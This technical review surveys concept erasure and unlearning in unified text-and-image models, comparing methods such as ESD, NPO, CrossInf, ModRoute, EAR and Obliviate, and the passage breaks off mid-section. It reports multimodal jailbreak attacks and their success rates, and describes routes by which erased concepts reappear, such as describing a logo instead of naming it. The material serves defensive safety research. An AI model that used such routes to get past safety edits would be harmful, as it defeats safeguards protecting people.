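# Keeping concept erasure consistent across text and image outputs in multimodal generative models

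## Unified text-and-image models and concept erasure

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as nudity, a brand or a particular person, but keeps its other abilities. Researchers developed it mainly on image generators, which take a sentence and return a picture. A unified model reads and produces both text and images, using a largely shared set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). This makes erasure harder to define, because a concept can disappear from the model's images but remain in its text, or the reverse.

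In *OBLIVIATE*, Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues (2026) erased the Coca-Cola logo from the images of three models. They tested each model with 556 prompts about the brand, and three vision-language models (models that look at an image and answer questions in text) voted on whether the logo was visible in each result. On Liquid, a unified model with about seven billion weights, the logo appeared in 94.60% of images before the erasure and 5.22% after it. On Janus-Pro, another unified model, the figure fell from 87.77% to 0.18% (one image, if each prompt produced one). On Emu3-Gen, it fell from 98.74% to 4.14%, but this model is a variant that its developers fine-tuned for images, so its text output matters less here.

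The 5.22% brand score counts only images, so it does not measure whether the edited Liquid can still describe the Coca-Cola logo in text. The training targeted only the choice of image tokens, so with the same score the model could still answer correctly that the logo is flowing white script on a red background. It might also have lost the ability to answer, because the edit changed layers that Liquid uses to generate both text and images.

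Protecting brands is one of several motives for erasure. *VisualErase* (2026) notes that image models learn from web-scale collections that are hard to filter exhaustively, so they can reproduce artists' styles, recognisable people and explicit material. Violent imagery is also a target for erasure. The survey *Multimodal Unlearning Across Vision, Language, Video, and Audio* (Sarwar, Dipta and colleagues, 2026) adds privacy as a motive, noting that a company may have to remove a private face after a deletion request and that retraining the whole model to do so is often impractical.

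The image generator Stable Diffusion shows the limits of the alternatives to concept erasure. Its first release included an output filter, but anyone with the weights could turn it off. For version 2.0, the developers filtered the training images and retrained the model, which took 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) tested versions 1.4 and 2.0 on 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 still produced 417.

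### Where text and images share weights

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. It is autoregressive, meaning that it repeatedly predicts the next token from the ones so far and appends it. The prediction is made by a transformer, a stack of layers that turns each token into a vector and passes information between the vectors. Designers have found several ways to generate images with such a network, and for erasure the important difference between them is how much of the model is used for both text and images.

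Chameleon and Liquid share the most between text and images. Both represent an image as a sequence of tokens, as they do text. Chameleon was trained from scratch, whereas Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) built Liquid from an existing language model, Gemma-7B. They reused Chameleon's image tokenizer, which encodes a 512 by 512 pixel image as a 32 by 32 grid of 1,024 tokens, each drawn from a set of 8,192 codes. They added these 8,192 codes to Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 text tokens and changed nothing else in the architecture. Text and image tokens therefore use the same embedding table, and a single output layer scores both as candidates for the next position. A special token marks the start of an image. Half of the 60 million training examples were plain text, and half were pairs of a caption and an image. The caption came first in most pairs, but Wu and colleagues reversed a fifth of them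 so that the model also learned to describe images.

In Liquid, the same layers therefore process the word "Coca-Cola" and the visual tokens for an image of a red can. The only language-model weights specific to either text or images are the vocabulary entries for their tokens.

Janus-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses one transformer with separate input and output components for understanding images and generating them. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Janus-Pro* that the two tasks call for different representations, and that using one encoder for both hurts understanding. A photograph that a user uploads therefore enters through an encoder that extracts high-level features, while a picture that the model draws consists of codes from a separate tokenizer with 16,384 entries. Small adaptors bring both into the transformer's input space. The language model's own prediction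 layer produces text, and a second, randomly initialized layer produces image codes. The Coke can that Janus-Pro recognizes in a photograph and the one that it draws therefore share only the language-model transformer, or backbone.

In another group of designs, a diffusion model generates the image instead of the language model. The language model passes it an internal representation of the prompt, called the conditioning, and the diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step to produce a picture. For the larger version of one such model, *BLIP3-o*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) froze an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and trained only a diffusion transformer of 1.4 billion weights on top of it. The frozen model processes the prompt together with extra learnable vectors, which pick up the relevant meaning as they pass through its layers. The diffusion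 transformer turns the result into a compact summary of an image's content, and a further diffusion stage turns that summary into pixels.

*OmniGen2* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works in a similar way, but its language model is smaller and passes its output to the diffusion transformer more directly. The language model emits a special token to start image generation, and the diffusion transformer then receives the vectors from the language model's final layer, but only those for text tokens. The language model stayed frozen for most of the training.

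In this last family, the outputs an edit can affect depend on which part of the model is edited. Editing only the diffusion part of BLIP3-o leaves its text unchanged, because that part plays no role in generating text. Editing the language model also changes the conditioning for the diffusion part, so it can affect both text and images. Liquid has no separate image generator to edit.

### Erasure in image models

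Many later methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which Gandikota and colleagues proposed in 2023. ESD needs the name of the concept to erase but no training images.

At each step a diffusion model takes a partly noisy image and predicts the noise in it. It can do this with the prompt or with an empty prompt, and the difference between the two predictions is what the prompt contributes. Ordinary generation exaggerates that difference so that the picture follows the prompt closely; this is classifier-free guidance. ESD trains the model to do the opposite for one particular concept. Its target is

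$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} - \eta\,(\epsilon_{c} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

The left side is the noise that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, should learn to predict for a partly denoised image when the prompt is the concept $c$. Both predictions on the right come from a frozen copy of the original model, with weights $\theta^*$, given the same image at the same step. The term $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the unconditional prediction, made with no prompt, and $\epsilon_{c}$ is the conditional prediction, made with the concept as the prompt. The bracket is the concept direction, the change in the prediction from adding the name "Van Gogh" as the prompt. The factor $\eta$ sets how strongly training pushes against that direction. With $\eta = 0$, the edited model would treat "Van Gogh" as an empty prompt. With $\eta = 1$, the target is twice the unconditional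 prediction minus the conditional one, so the name steers the picture away from Van Gogh.

The formula follows from a statement about probabilities. Gandikota and colleagues want an image $x$ to become less likely the more recognisably it shows $c$:

$$P_{\theta}(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c \mid x)^{\eta}}$$

Bayes' rule replaces $P(c \mid x)$ with $P(x \mid c)P(c)/P(x)$. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to the image eliminates $P(c)$, which does not depend on $x$, and leaves $\nabla \log P(x) - \eta(\nabla \log P(x \mid c) - \nabla \log P(x))$. A diffusion model's noise predictions stand in for these gradients, and substituting them gives the target above.

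Training takes only 1,000 steps, with one example per step. The model being edited produces partly denoised images of the concept. The frozen copy makes its two predictions on each image, and a squared-error loss trains the edited model to match their combination.

The effect of erasure depended on which weights were tuned. The prompt influences the image through the cross-attention layers. When Gandikota and colleagues tuned only those layers (a variant they call ESD-x), Van Gogh's style disappeared when the prompt contained his name, and other painters' styles hardly changed. When they tuned the other layers (ESD-u), aspects of the style disappeared whatever the prompt said, including from images in the style of other artists. They recommend ESD-u for nudity, because the model can generate nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. In unified models too, cutting the link between a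 name and an image is a smaller change than removing the ability to make the image.

ESD was a starting point for later erasure methods and now serves as a baseline. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) compares against it, and in *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) it trails a newer method, CeFlune, in both erasure and general image generation on Stable Diffusion 3. CeFlune raised the average erasure rate on that model from 31.42% to 96.83%. In the same comparison, SAeUron reached an erasure rate of 100% on the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the score for general image generation fell from 25.75 to 14.07. A model that has lost most of its ability to generate images will also pass an erasure test, so an erasure score means little without a measure of utility, which is how well the model still does everything that was not meant to be erased.

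All the work above concerns diffusion models. *EAR* (2025) and Shakibania and colleagues both observe that there are still few erasure methods for models that generate images by predicting visual tokens.

### Unlearning in language models

Work on text usually goes by the wider name of unlearning, which covers the removal of data, facts or abilities from a trained model. The objective normally has two parts, which Sarwar and colleagues write as

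$$\min_{\theta}\; F_{\text{forget}}(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, F_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_r)$$

The forget set $D_f$ contains examples of what the model should forget, the retain set $D_r$ contains examples of what it should keep, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between forgetting and retaining. The basic methods differ mostly in how they make the model forget.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so each step makes the forget examples less probable. The objective has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower bound. If training continues too long, the model's general language ability collapses.

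Negative preference optimization, or NPO, is what *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) offered as a "simple drop-in fix" for that problem. It treats each forget example as an answer that somebody has rejected, with no preferred answer beside it, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

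where $\pi_{\theta}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the current model gives to answer $y$ for prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. As the ratio falls towards zero the loss levels off and the push on that example fades, a weighting that *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) credits with preventing the runaway. Let $\beta$ shrink to zero and the brake disappears: NPO becomes plain gradient ascent again, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

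Representation misdirection (RMU) acts on a model's activations, the intermediate vectors its layers compute on the way to an output, rather than on its answers. According to Shakibania and colleagues, it identifies suspicious activations and maps them to random noise. The later layers then have little information from which to produce the unwanted answer.

Later work has refined these methods, as it has ESD. Gradient ascent and NPO fit some unified models better than others because they need a probability for a sequence of tokens. Liquid assigns one to both images and text, so in principle either loss could be used on both. BLIP3-o generates images by diffusion and has no such probability for them, so an edit to its image side has to look more like ESD.

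### Four routes, and when a concept is gone

A unified model takes text or images as input and produces text or images as output. An erased concept can reappear in any of the four combinations of input and output.

| Route | A test with the Coca-Cola logo | The concept survives if |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-text | Ask what the logo looks like | The answer describes it |
| Text-to-image | Ask for a can of Coca-Cola on a beach | The logo is in the picture |
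| Image-to-text | Show a photograph of a can and ask for the brand | The answer names it |
| Image-to-image | Show the photograph and ask for the same can on a beach | The logo is in the new picture |

Image editing may be a weak point for concept erasure. For editing tasks, OmniGen2 feeds fine visual detail from the user's photograph directly into the diffusion transformer, alongside the vectors from the language model. Wu and colleagues designed it this way to preserve detail in edits. The design also suggests that a logo could be copied from the original picture into the edited one even if the language model could no longer recognize it.

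Cross-modal leakage occurs when an erased concept reappears through a modality in which it was not erased. Sarwar and colleagues list it as an open problem and cite studies in which safety or privacy training on text did not reliably carry over to images, audio or joint reasoning.

To say how much leaks, let the residual rate $r_p$ be the share of test prompts on route $p$ whose output still contains the concept:

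$$r_p = \frac{\text{test prompts on route } p \text{ whose output contains the concept}}{\text{all test prompts on route } p}$$

For the edited Liquid model, the brand score gives $r_p = 5.22\%$ on the text-to-image route. The other three entries are blank because they haven't been tested. They are harder to measure than they look from the formula, since each rate depends on the choice of prompts and on the method used to detect the concept in the output.

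A concept is jointly absent when its residual rate is at or below a stated limit $\tau$ on every route, which is the same as a condition on the worst one:

$$\max_{p}\, r_p \le \tau$$

Consistency, meaning that text and images agree about whether the concept exists, is a weaker requirement than a limit on the residual rate for every route. A model that still produces the concept on 40% of prompts in both text and images is perfectly consistent, but it fails a 5% limit on every route. A model with residual rates of 1%, 4%, 2% and 3% passes, although its rates are less even.

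Averages mislead in a related way. Rates of 2%, 2%, 2% and 54% across four routes average 15%, which suggests moderate success. The maximum is a better measure because a user who wants the concept only has to find the route with the 54% rate.

The limit has to be set by judgment rather than derived mathematically. It should be near zero for sexual images of a real person, but perhaps not for a soft-drink logo. Some people will not want a concept erased from both text and images. For example, a brand owner who objects to fake advertisements may not mind if a model can explain what the company sells.

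Measuring routes one by one also misses the ways a unified model can chain them, using its earlier outputs as context for later ones. Chen and colleagues count this ability among the attractions of models like BLIP3-o, because it allows a user to refine an image over several rounds or the model to reason in steps. It also gives an erased concept an indirect way to reappear. For example, a user could ask the model to describe the packaging of the world's best-known cola and then to draw what it has described. If the model can still produce the description as text, that text becomes the prompt for the image, and the brand's name need never appear. The same can happen in reverse, when the model draws something and then captions it.

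It is uncertain how well an image-side edit would hold up against this, but there are reasons to worry. ESD-x is designed to respond to the concept's name, and a capable language model doesn't need the name. Chen and colleagues report that BLIP3-o can interpret a prompt such as "An animal with a long nose" without anyone rewriting it first. In the Coca-Cola experiment, Shakibania and colleagues tried training the erasure on a full description of the lettering and its colours instead of the words "Coca-Cola logo". The logo still appeared in 54.50% of Liquid's images, compared with 5.22% when they trained on the short name. This suggests that the name and the description are not interchangeable, although the result concerns the choice of training words and doesn't show that a description gets past an edit trained on the name. A tester who puts the brand's name in every prompt would not learn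 how the edit handles descriptions.

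## The case for erasing a concept once, in the shared weights

If an edit only cuts the link between a brand's name and its logo, users can still get the logo by describing it. One response is to remove the concept from the shared backbone. If the backbone can no longer represent the Coca-Cola logo, the model cannot describe or draw it, whether the user asks by name, by description or with a photograph.

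The argument rests on a simple structure:

$$\text{prompt} \longrightarrow h \longrightarrow \begin{cases}\text{text}\\ \text{image}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ denotes the activations at a backbone layer that all information from the prompt must pass through. Suppose an edit makes $h$ the same for a prompt about Coca-Cola as for a prompt about an unnamed soft drink. Then neither the text nor the image can contain anything specific to Coca-Cola, because both get their information about the prompt only through $h$. The same holds for chained requests. Separate edits for text and images don't guarantee this, because each can leave its own gaps.

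Another reason to edit Liquid only once is that two separate edits would train the same shared layers twice, and the later edit might undo part of the earlier one.

This argument assumes that the edit changes a representation both outputs use. Training on text doesn't check that, because the loss measures only the output words. The loss can fall just as far if the edit leaves $h$ unchanged and alters only the last step from $h$ to words, in which case the image side would still receive the concept. Some designs also bypass $h$, as OmniGen2 does with its direct path from a user's photograph to the edited picture. Whether the assumption holds may therefore depend on the model and the method.

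### Text-only unlearning in models that read images

The idea comes from safety research. In *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024) asked whether unlearning on text alone could stop a vision-language model from complying with harmful requests made partly through images. In such a model, an encoder turns the image into vectors, a projection layer maps those vectors into the language model's input space, and the language model writes the answer. All user input passes through the language model, so they trained only that part, using LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added beside frozen weights.

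Their loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\eta_h\, \ell(x_h, y_h) + \eta_r\, \ell(x_h, y_r) + \eta_u\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, p_\theta;\, x_n\big)$$

The function $\ell(x, y)$ is the usual language-model loss, which is high when the model gives answer $y$ a low probability after prompt $x$. The first term has a minus sign, so training performs gradient ascent on the loss for the harmful answer $y_h$ to a harmful prompt $x_h$. The second term raises the probability of a refusal $y_r$ to the same prompt. The third penalises differences between the output distributions of the edited model $p_\theta$ and the original $p_{\text{ref}}$ on ordinary prompts $x_n$, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Chakraborty and colleagues set the weights $\eta_h$, $\eta_r$ and $\eta_u$ to 0.5, 1 and 1.

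The tests used LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6, two open models with about seven billion weights each. The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that get an answer the safety classifier Llama Guard classifies as harmful. On Jailbreak in Pieces, a set of attacks that combine pictures with text, the rate fell from 75.69% to 7.52% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 54.86% to 2.08% for LLaVA-1.6. On a sample of another set, JailBreakV, it fell from 37.5% to 1.79% and from 40.72% to 1.57%, respectively. Three volunteers, who didn't know which model had written which answer, found a similar drop on Jailbreak in Pieces, from 92% to 7.69% for LLaVA-1.5. Accuracy on ordinary questions about pictures barely changed.

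Unlearning on text was also faster, taking 2.21 hours for LLaVA-1.5 compared with 14.71 hours for pictures with text on the same kind of processor. The longer run also worked less well, leaving 28.47% of Jailbreak in Pieces attacks successful.

Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment shows that unlearning with varied text works better than unlearning with a narrow set of images, but this isn't enough to support their conclusion that multimodal unlearning adds nothing. The multimodal run took its harmful examples from FigStep, a small set of images of written instructions, and they attribute its weaker result to poor coverage. When they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 to refuse, using the larger and more varied JailBreakV set, attack success on Jailbreak in Pieces fell to 7.86%, almost the same as for text-only unlearning. The experiment doesn't show how well equally varied images would have worked with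 the same unlearning loss.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that in many multimodal safety benchmarks, the written question already reveals what is dangerous in the picture, so a model can refuse based on the text alone and text-only training looks sufficient. This is a serious problem for some of the evidence, but less so for Jailbreak in Pieces, which puts the harmful content in the image and keeps the wording harmless.

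A more basic difficulty for concept erasure is that the loss taught the model to stop complying with certain requests, which a model can do while still knowing the concept. In one example, the researchers showed the edited LLaVA-1.5 a picture of drug equipment and asked how to plant the objects on a plane. The model declined to help, but first identified the objects as crack pipes. That is a good answer from a model with safety training, but it would be a failure on the image-to-text route for a model that is supposed to have lost the concept.

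LLaVA also writes only text, so the experiments cover text-to-text and image-to-text. They show transfer across inputs, but concept erasure in a unified model needs transfer across outputs. The difference matters because a change in LLaVA's last layer affects every answer, with or without a picture in the question, while a change in Janus-Pro's text prediction layer alone can't affect the images. The other experiments in this section have the same limitation.

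### Transfer in each direction

*One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) used the same three-term loss with the same weights, but tested transfer in both directions and on three model designs. LLaVA-1.5 passes image features to the language model through a small projection network. InstructBLIP first compresses them into 32 vectors. IDEFICS feeds them in through extra attention layers spread throughout the language model.

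To test text-to-image transfer, they trained each model to forget 1,500 harmful text examples and then attacked it with 500 FigStep images. To test image-to-text transfer, they trained on 1,500 attacks from JailBreakV and then asked 72 text-only questions, six on each of 12 harmful subjects that also occur in the training images. They trained only the language model in both tests. The main figures in the table are the shares of answers, before and after unlearning, that contain no refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The figures in brackets are the shares that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe.

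| Model | Trained on text, attacked with images | Trained on images, attacked with text |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 85.6% → 0.9% (33.8% → 0.4%) | 73.6% → 40.3% (36.1% → 13.9%) |
| InstructBLIP | 96.6% → 4.4% (12.4% → 0.0%) | 95.2% → 3.1% (15.3% → 2.8%) |
| IDEFICS | 92.6% → 0.0% (0.3% → 0.0%) | 100.0% → 31.9% (31.9% → 9.7%) |

Unlearning on text carried over to images almost completely in all three models. Unlearning on images carried over to text in InstructBLIP, but much of the targeted content remained in the other two. Balaji and colleagues attribute this to how tightly each model's design couples images to language, which is plausible but rests on only three models. It is also unsettled which direction transfers better, since *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) reports the opposite asymmetry for knowledge.

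They also varied which part of the model they trained on the image attacks. Training the language model reduced the success of text attacks in every design, but training only the vision encoder, or only the component that connects it to the language model, never did. This favours editing the shared language model, although the failure of the other two was nearly guaranteed, because a question without a picture makes little or no use of the components that process pictures.

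Balaji and colleagues also compared each model's internal vectors before and after unlearning, using a similarity score that equals 1 when nothing has changed. The vectors stayed nearly the same in the early and middle layers and changed mainly in the last ones. In LLaVA, text unlearning almost eliminated compliance with image attacks, even though the internal vectors for harmful images had hardly changed (similarity 0.95). The researchers conclude that the edit moved a decision boundary near the output and left the representation in place. In the other five combinations of model and transfer direction, larger changes in the vectors went with stronger transfer, which fits the shared-weights view better. But the LLaVA result shows that unlearning can transfer almost completely between input types without the edit reaching a deeper shared representation. In a unified model, such an edit could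 stop the text output without changing the images.

Attacks that present harmful text as an image support the same conclusion. The researchers made 90 such images in 11 styles, including role-play, other languages and encoded text, and tested them on the models that had unlearned on text. Between 57.7% and 69.2% of the answers contained no refusal, and Llama Guard flagged 16.3% to 39.4% as unsafe. The same models had resisted the plainer FigStep images, so they still retained much of what they appeared to have forgotten.

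### What weight targeting changed

To improve transfer, Balaji and colleagues propose CrossInf, which trains only the adapter blocks that matter most for the other modality. A block is one adapted module in one layer, such as the query projection in layer 15. Each block $b$ gets a score:

$$S^{(b)} = \sum_{i,j}\left|\left[\,G_{\text{cross}}^{(b)}\,\big(C^{(b)}\big)^{-1}\big(G_{f}^{(b)}\big)^{\top}\right]_{ij}\right|$$

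Each row of $G_f^{(b)}$ measures how strongly one forget example would change the block, using the size of the gradient for each of the adapter's two matrices. $G_{\text{cross}}^{(b)}$ does the same for a small set of probes in the other modality, which the method uses only for scoring. The matrix $C^{(b)}$, computed from the forget examples, corrects for the gradients' overall scale. A block scores highly if changing it to forget the images should also affect the text. CrossInf then trains the top 30% or 50% of blocks with the original loss and freezes the rest. Scoring takes less than two minutes.

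After unlearning on images, the share of answers to text attacks that Llama Guard judged unsafe fell from 13.9% to 1.4% in LLaVA and to zero in InstructBLIP and IDEFICS. The results changed much less when any answer without a refusal phrase was counted as unsafe. By that measure, the share rose from 40.3% to 43.1% in LLaVA and from 3.1% to 5.9% in InstructBLIP, and fell from 31.9% to 27.8% in IDEFICS. Balaji and colleagues explain that LLaVA often fell into loops, such as repeating "I don't know", which contain neither a refusal phrase nor anything harmful. This accounts for some of the gap between the two measures. However, when three people labelled a sample of answers from before and after unlearning, they found that Llama Guard had missed 74% of the unsafe answers given after unlearning, so the true figure for LLaVA is probably well above 1.4%.

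CrossInf also appeared to fix the weakness to text presented as an image, with non-refusals falling to 47.1% in LLaVA, 13.5% in InstructBLIP and 3.8% in IDEFICS. These figures use whichever share of blocks did best on the same test. With the shares that the researchers chose for their transfer experiments, the non-refusal rates are 62.5%, 63.5% and 22.1%, and InstructBLIP does slightly worse than with ordinary unlearning (57.7%). Llama Guard flagged nothing in any of these cases, but its misses make that result less reliable here too.

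After unlearning on images, accuracy on ordinary visual questions changed by no more than a percentage point for LLaVA and InstructBLIP. For IDEFICS, it fell from 23.7% to 11.5% with ordinary unlearning but rose to 31.7% with CrossInf. Neither IDEFICS figure supports a firm conclusion, because a run with nominally the same setup as the ordinary unlearning, in the experiment on which part to train, gave 28.5%. That run also left 4.2% of text attacks without a refusal, compared with 31.9% in the ordinary unlearning run.

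### Which examples need the image

*Words Before Pixels* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether text data is enough, by holding the examples fixed and changing only their form. It used VLGuard, a set of safe and unsafe questions about images. The combined version of each example kept the image and the question. The text-only version replaced the image with a one-sentence caption. The image-only version paired the image with a longer description, so the model was unlearning a description instead of an answer to the unsafe question, and this version isn't fully comparable with the other two.

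In one experiment, researchers trained LLaVA-1.5 with the unlearning method NPO on 341 examples in each form and then asked it unsafe questions about images. It refused or gave an irrelevant answer to 47.6% of them after training on text captions, 35.5% after images and 32.6% after the combined form, compared with 28.7% before any unlearning. Captions therefore worked best, even though the test included images. Mixing forms and adding data, with 500 combined and 1,000 text examples, raised the figure to 97.5%, but the model also refused or gave an irrelevant answer to 35.1% of safe questions.

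Their method, ModRoute, decides example by example whether to use the image. For each combined example $i$ it computes

$$G_i = \frac{1}{|v_i|}\sum_{k}\left|\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{forget}}(x_i)}{\partial v_{i,k}}\right|$$

where $v_i$ holds the image's normalised pixel values. The score is the average sensitivity of the forgetting loss to a small change in a pixel. ModRoute converts the highest-scoring fraction $\gamma$ to text and keeps the rest as they are, and it updates the scores as the model changes. It does the same for the examples that the model should retain. This may look backwards, since the examples most sensitive to the image are the ones that lose it. The reasoning of Yao and colleagues is that a high score means the update would push hard on the model's visual processing and damage it, while a caption can often convey what the model should forget.

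LLaVA refused or sidestepped 97.6% of unsafe questions when a selected half of the examples was converted, compared with 49.0% for a random half, 43.2% when none were converted and 46.3% when all were. The advantage over a random half held across five random seeds, but LLaVA also refused or sidestepped more safe questions, up from 10.6% to 30.5%. On a newer model, Qwen3-VL-4B, the same setting reached 97.8% and affected only 2.3% of safe questions. However, a random half did nearly as well on that model (95.7%), and text alone reached 89.9%.

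The result that matters most for concept erasure comes from a test in which Yao and colleagues taught LLaVA facts about invented people, each tied to a face, and then tried to make it forget some of them. Before unlearning, its recall of the facts to be forgotten was 0.90. Unlearning with the original images lowered this to 0.68, and converting all the examples to text lowered it to 0.65. Converting a quarter of the examples with ModRoute lowered it to 0.30, but recall of the other people's facts also fell, from 0.93 to 0.65. Yao and colleagues say their findings apply most directly to targets that can be expressed in words, and that identities, styles and copyrighted images may need stronger supervision from images.

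Faces and logos are among the main targets of concept erasure. A caption can state what makes a bomb recipe harmful, but it conveys much less of what makes a face or a logo recognisable. This weakens the claim that text data is enough. It doesn't refute the argument for a single edit, which can use text and images together on the same weights, though this takes more resources.

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Meta-Unlearning*, propose a way to make the edit itself using only text. They found that a language backbone could forget something when tested alone, then produce it again once they reconnected the visual components and supplied an image. Their method adjusts the backbone's starting weights before the edit. An inner loop applies a few steps of text-only unlearning. An outer loop puts the resulting backbone back into the full model, measures forgetting and utility on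 questions with images, and adjusts the starting weights so that the next round of text-only steps will work better there. On average across two models and two sets of memes, accuracy on the material to be forgotten was 10.52 points lower than with the best competing method, and accuracy on retained material was 20.10 points higher than with the best competitor on that measure.

The same approach could suit a unified model, because the edit stays in the backbone while the outer loop tests the whole system. The outer loop would have to score generated images as well as text, which would require some of the image data and computation that text-only unlearning avoids.

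## The case for erasing each output separately

A loss computed on words doesn't measure what the model draws, so the alternative to a single edit is to give each output its own forget objective. One loss makes the model less likely to write about the Coca-Cola logo, and another makes it less likely to draw it. Both losses can change the same weights, but their training signals are separate, so a failure to erase the logo from images is detectable even when erasure from text succeeds.

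The main argument for erasing each output separately is that a unified model predicts words and visual tokens under different conditions, even when the same layers produce both. In the sentence "The can shows the Coca-Cola logo", a single name carries the concept, and making that name unlikely removes most of the concept. An image has 1,024 tokens in Liquid and 4,096 in Emu3-Gen, and no single token represents the logo. The logo appears only when a decoder turns the whole sequence into pixels, and many sequences produce a recognisable version. Shakibania and colleagues add that brand marks use simple shapes and colours that survive distortion, so a method that suppresses one set of tokens may leave similar-looking alternatives untouched.

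The way the model samples its output also differs. Token-based image models use classifier-free guidance, as diffusion models do, but they apply it to logits, the raw scores that the model gives to each candidate for the next token:

$$z_{\text{guided}} = z_{\varnothing} + s\,(z_{c} - z_{\varnothing})$$

Here $z_c$ and $z_{\varnothing}$ are the logits with and without the prompt, and $s$ is the guidance scale, which defaults to 7 for Liquid, 5 for Janus-Pro and 3 for Emu3-Gen. If an edit to Janus-Pro shrinks the concept's contribution (the difference in the bracket) to a fifth of its original size, guidance multiplies it by five and restores the strength it had before the edit without guidance. Text generation usually has no such step, so an edit that keeps the concept out of the text might be too weak to keep it out of the images.

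A model's text and image outputs may also draw on different knowledge. In modal aphasia, for example, a model reproduces a picture from memory but can't describe it accurately. Janus-Pro has a separate output layer for images, which receives no gradient from a loss on the text.

### Why diffusion-style erasure fails on visual tokens

Images need their own loss, but applying ESD directly to visual tokens doesn't work. In a diffusion model, ESD compares two predictions, one with the concept as the prompt and one without. Both start from the same noisy image, so any difference between them comes from the prompt.

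A token-based model builds its image piece by piece. The obvious way to adapt ESD to such a model is to generate one sequence with the concept as the prompt and another with an empty prompt, then compare the predictions at each position. But by the 300th token, the two partial images may show different scenes, so the difference between the predictions reflects everything that differs between the scenes, not just the concept. When Shakibania and colleagues tried this on Liquid, the model's general image quality collapsed well before the Coca-Cola logo disappeared.

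A diffusion model also updates the whole picture at every step, whereas a visual token covers one small patch. Most patches in a picture of a church or a can have little to do with the concept being erased. *EAR* (June 2025) tested ESD on randomly chosen patches in Janus-Pro. The images deteriorated, and erasing "nudity" did not affect images generated from prompts that said "naked".

Choosing which layers to edit is another problem. ESD-x edits cross-attention layers, but Janus-Pro's backbone has none, because the prompt and the image tokens pass through the same transformer. Editing that transformer changes weights that the model also uses to write text.

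### EAR: training on windows of an image

In *EAR*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues adapted ESD to Janus-Pro by using pairs of prompts. The target prompt contains the concept, and the surrogate prompt describes the same scene with something else in its place. For example, a pair might describe a church on a hill and an empty hill. A frozen copy of the model processes both prompts, and the model in training processes only the target prompt. Ideally, the trained model's internal vectors $h$ for the image would move to

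$$h_{\text{sur}} - \eta\,(h_{\text{tar}} - h_{\text{sur}})$$

where $h_{\text{sur}}$ and $h_{\text{tar}}$ come from the frozen copy. This is the ESD target with the surrogate prompt in place of the empty one.

Matching this target one patch at a time damaged the images, so the researchers made two changes. Windowed gradient accumulation divides the image's tokens into consecutive windows and adds up the loss over each window $W$ before any update:

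$$\mathcal{L}_{W} = \sum_{t \in W} \left\| h_t^{\text{edited}} - h_t^{\text{sur}} \right\|_2^2$$

As published, this formula pulls the model towards the surrogate but does not push it away from the target. Thresholded loss masking then discards the gradient for any window whose loss is below 0.05. A low loss means the edited model's vectors already match the surrogate's, so the window probably shows sky or grass that needs no change.

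The best window length was 100 tokens for nudity, 48 for churches and 24 for Van Gogh's style. Training took only 50 steps and changed five layers of the backbone. Changing four layers made the erasure too weak, and changing eight or ten made the model lose unrelated concepts.

Fan and colleagues also built a benchmark, Erase Concept Generator and Visual Filter (ECGVF), to supply the prompt pairs. For each concept, six language models each write ten pairs in each of three rounds. Janus-Pro then generates an image from each prompt, and an image classifier checks the images for the concept. Fan and colleagues keep a pair for training only if the target prompt produces the concept and the surrogate prompt doesn't.

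After the edit, a classifier found churches in 11% of images for church prompts and Van Gogh's style in 8% of images for prompts that named him, down from 100% for both. Nudity was harder to erase. On 1,539 prompts that hint at nudity through metaphor and indirect wording, the number of images with nudity fell from 888 to 382, so about a quarter of the prompts still produced it. Erasing nudity also reduced image quality the most. The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a model's images differ statistically from a reference set (lower is better), rose from 25.37 to 50.42.

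### Obliviate: training on whole images

Shakibania and colleagues published Obliviate a year later, in June 2026. Like ESD, it pushes the model away from the concept, but it trains the model to do this differently.

Training starts with a frozen copy of the model, the teacher, which draws the concept from a prompt $c$ such as "Coca-Cola logo". This gives a complete sequence of image tokens, $\hat{x}_1, \dots, \hat{x}_N$, called a rollout. The teacher then processes this one sequence twice, once with the prompt $c$ and once with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. At every position $k$, the two predictions follow the same partial image, $\hat{x}_{<k}$, which Shakibania and colleagues call a shared visual prefix. This restores what ESD has in diffusion models, where both predictions start from the same picture. The target logits are

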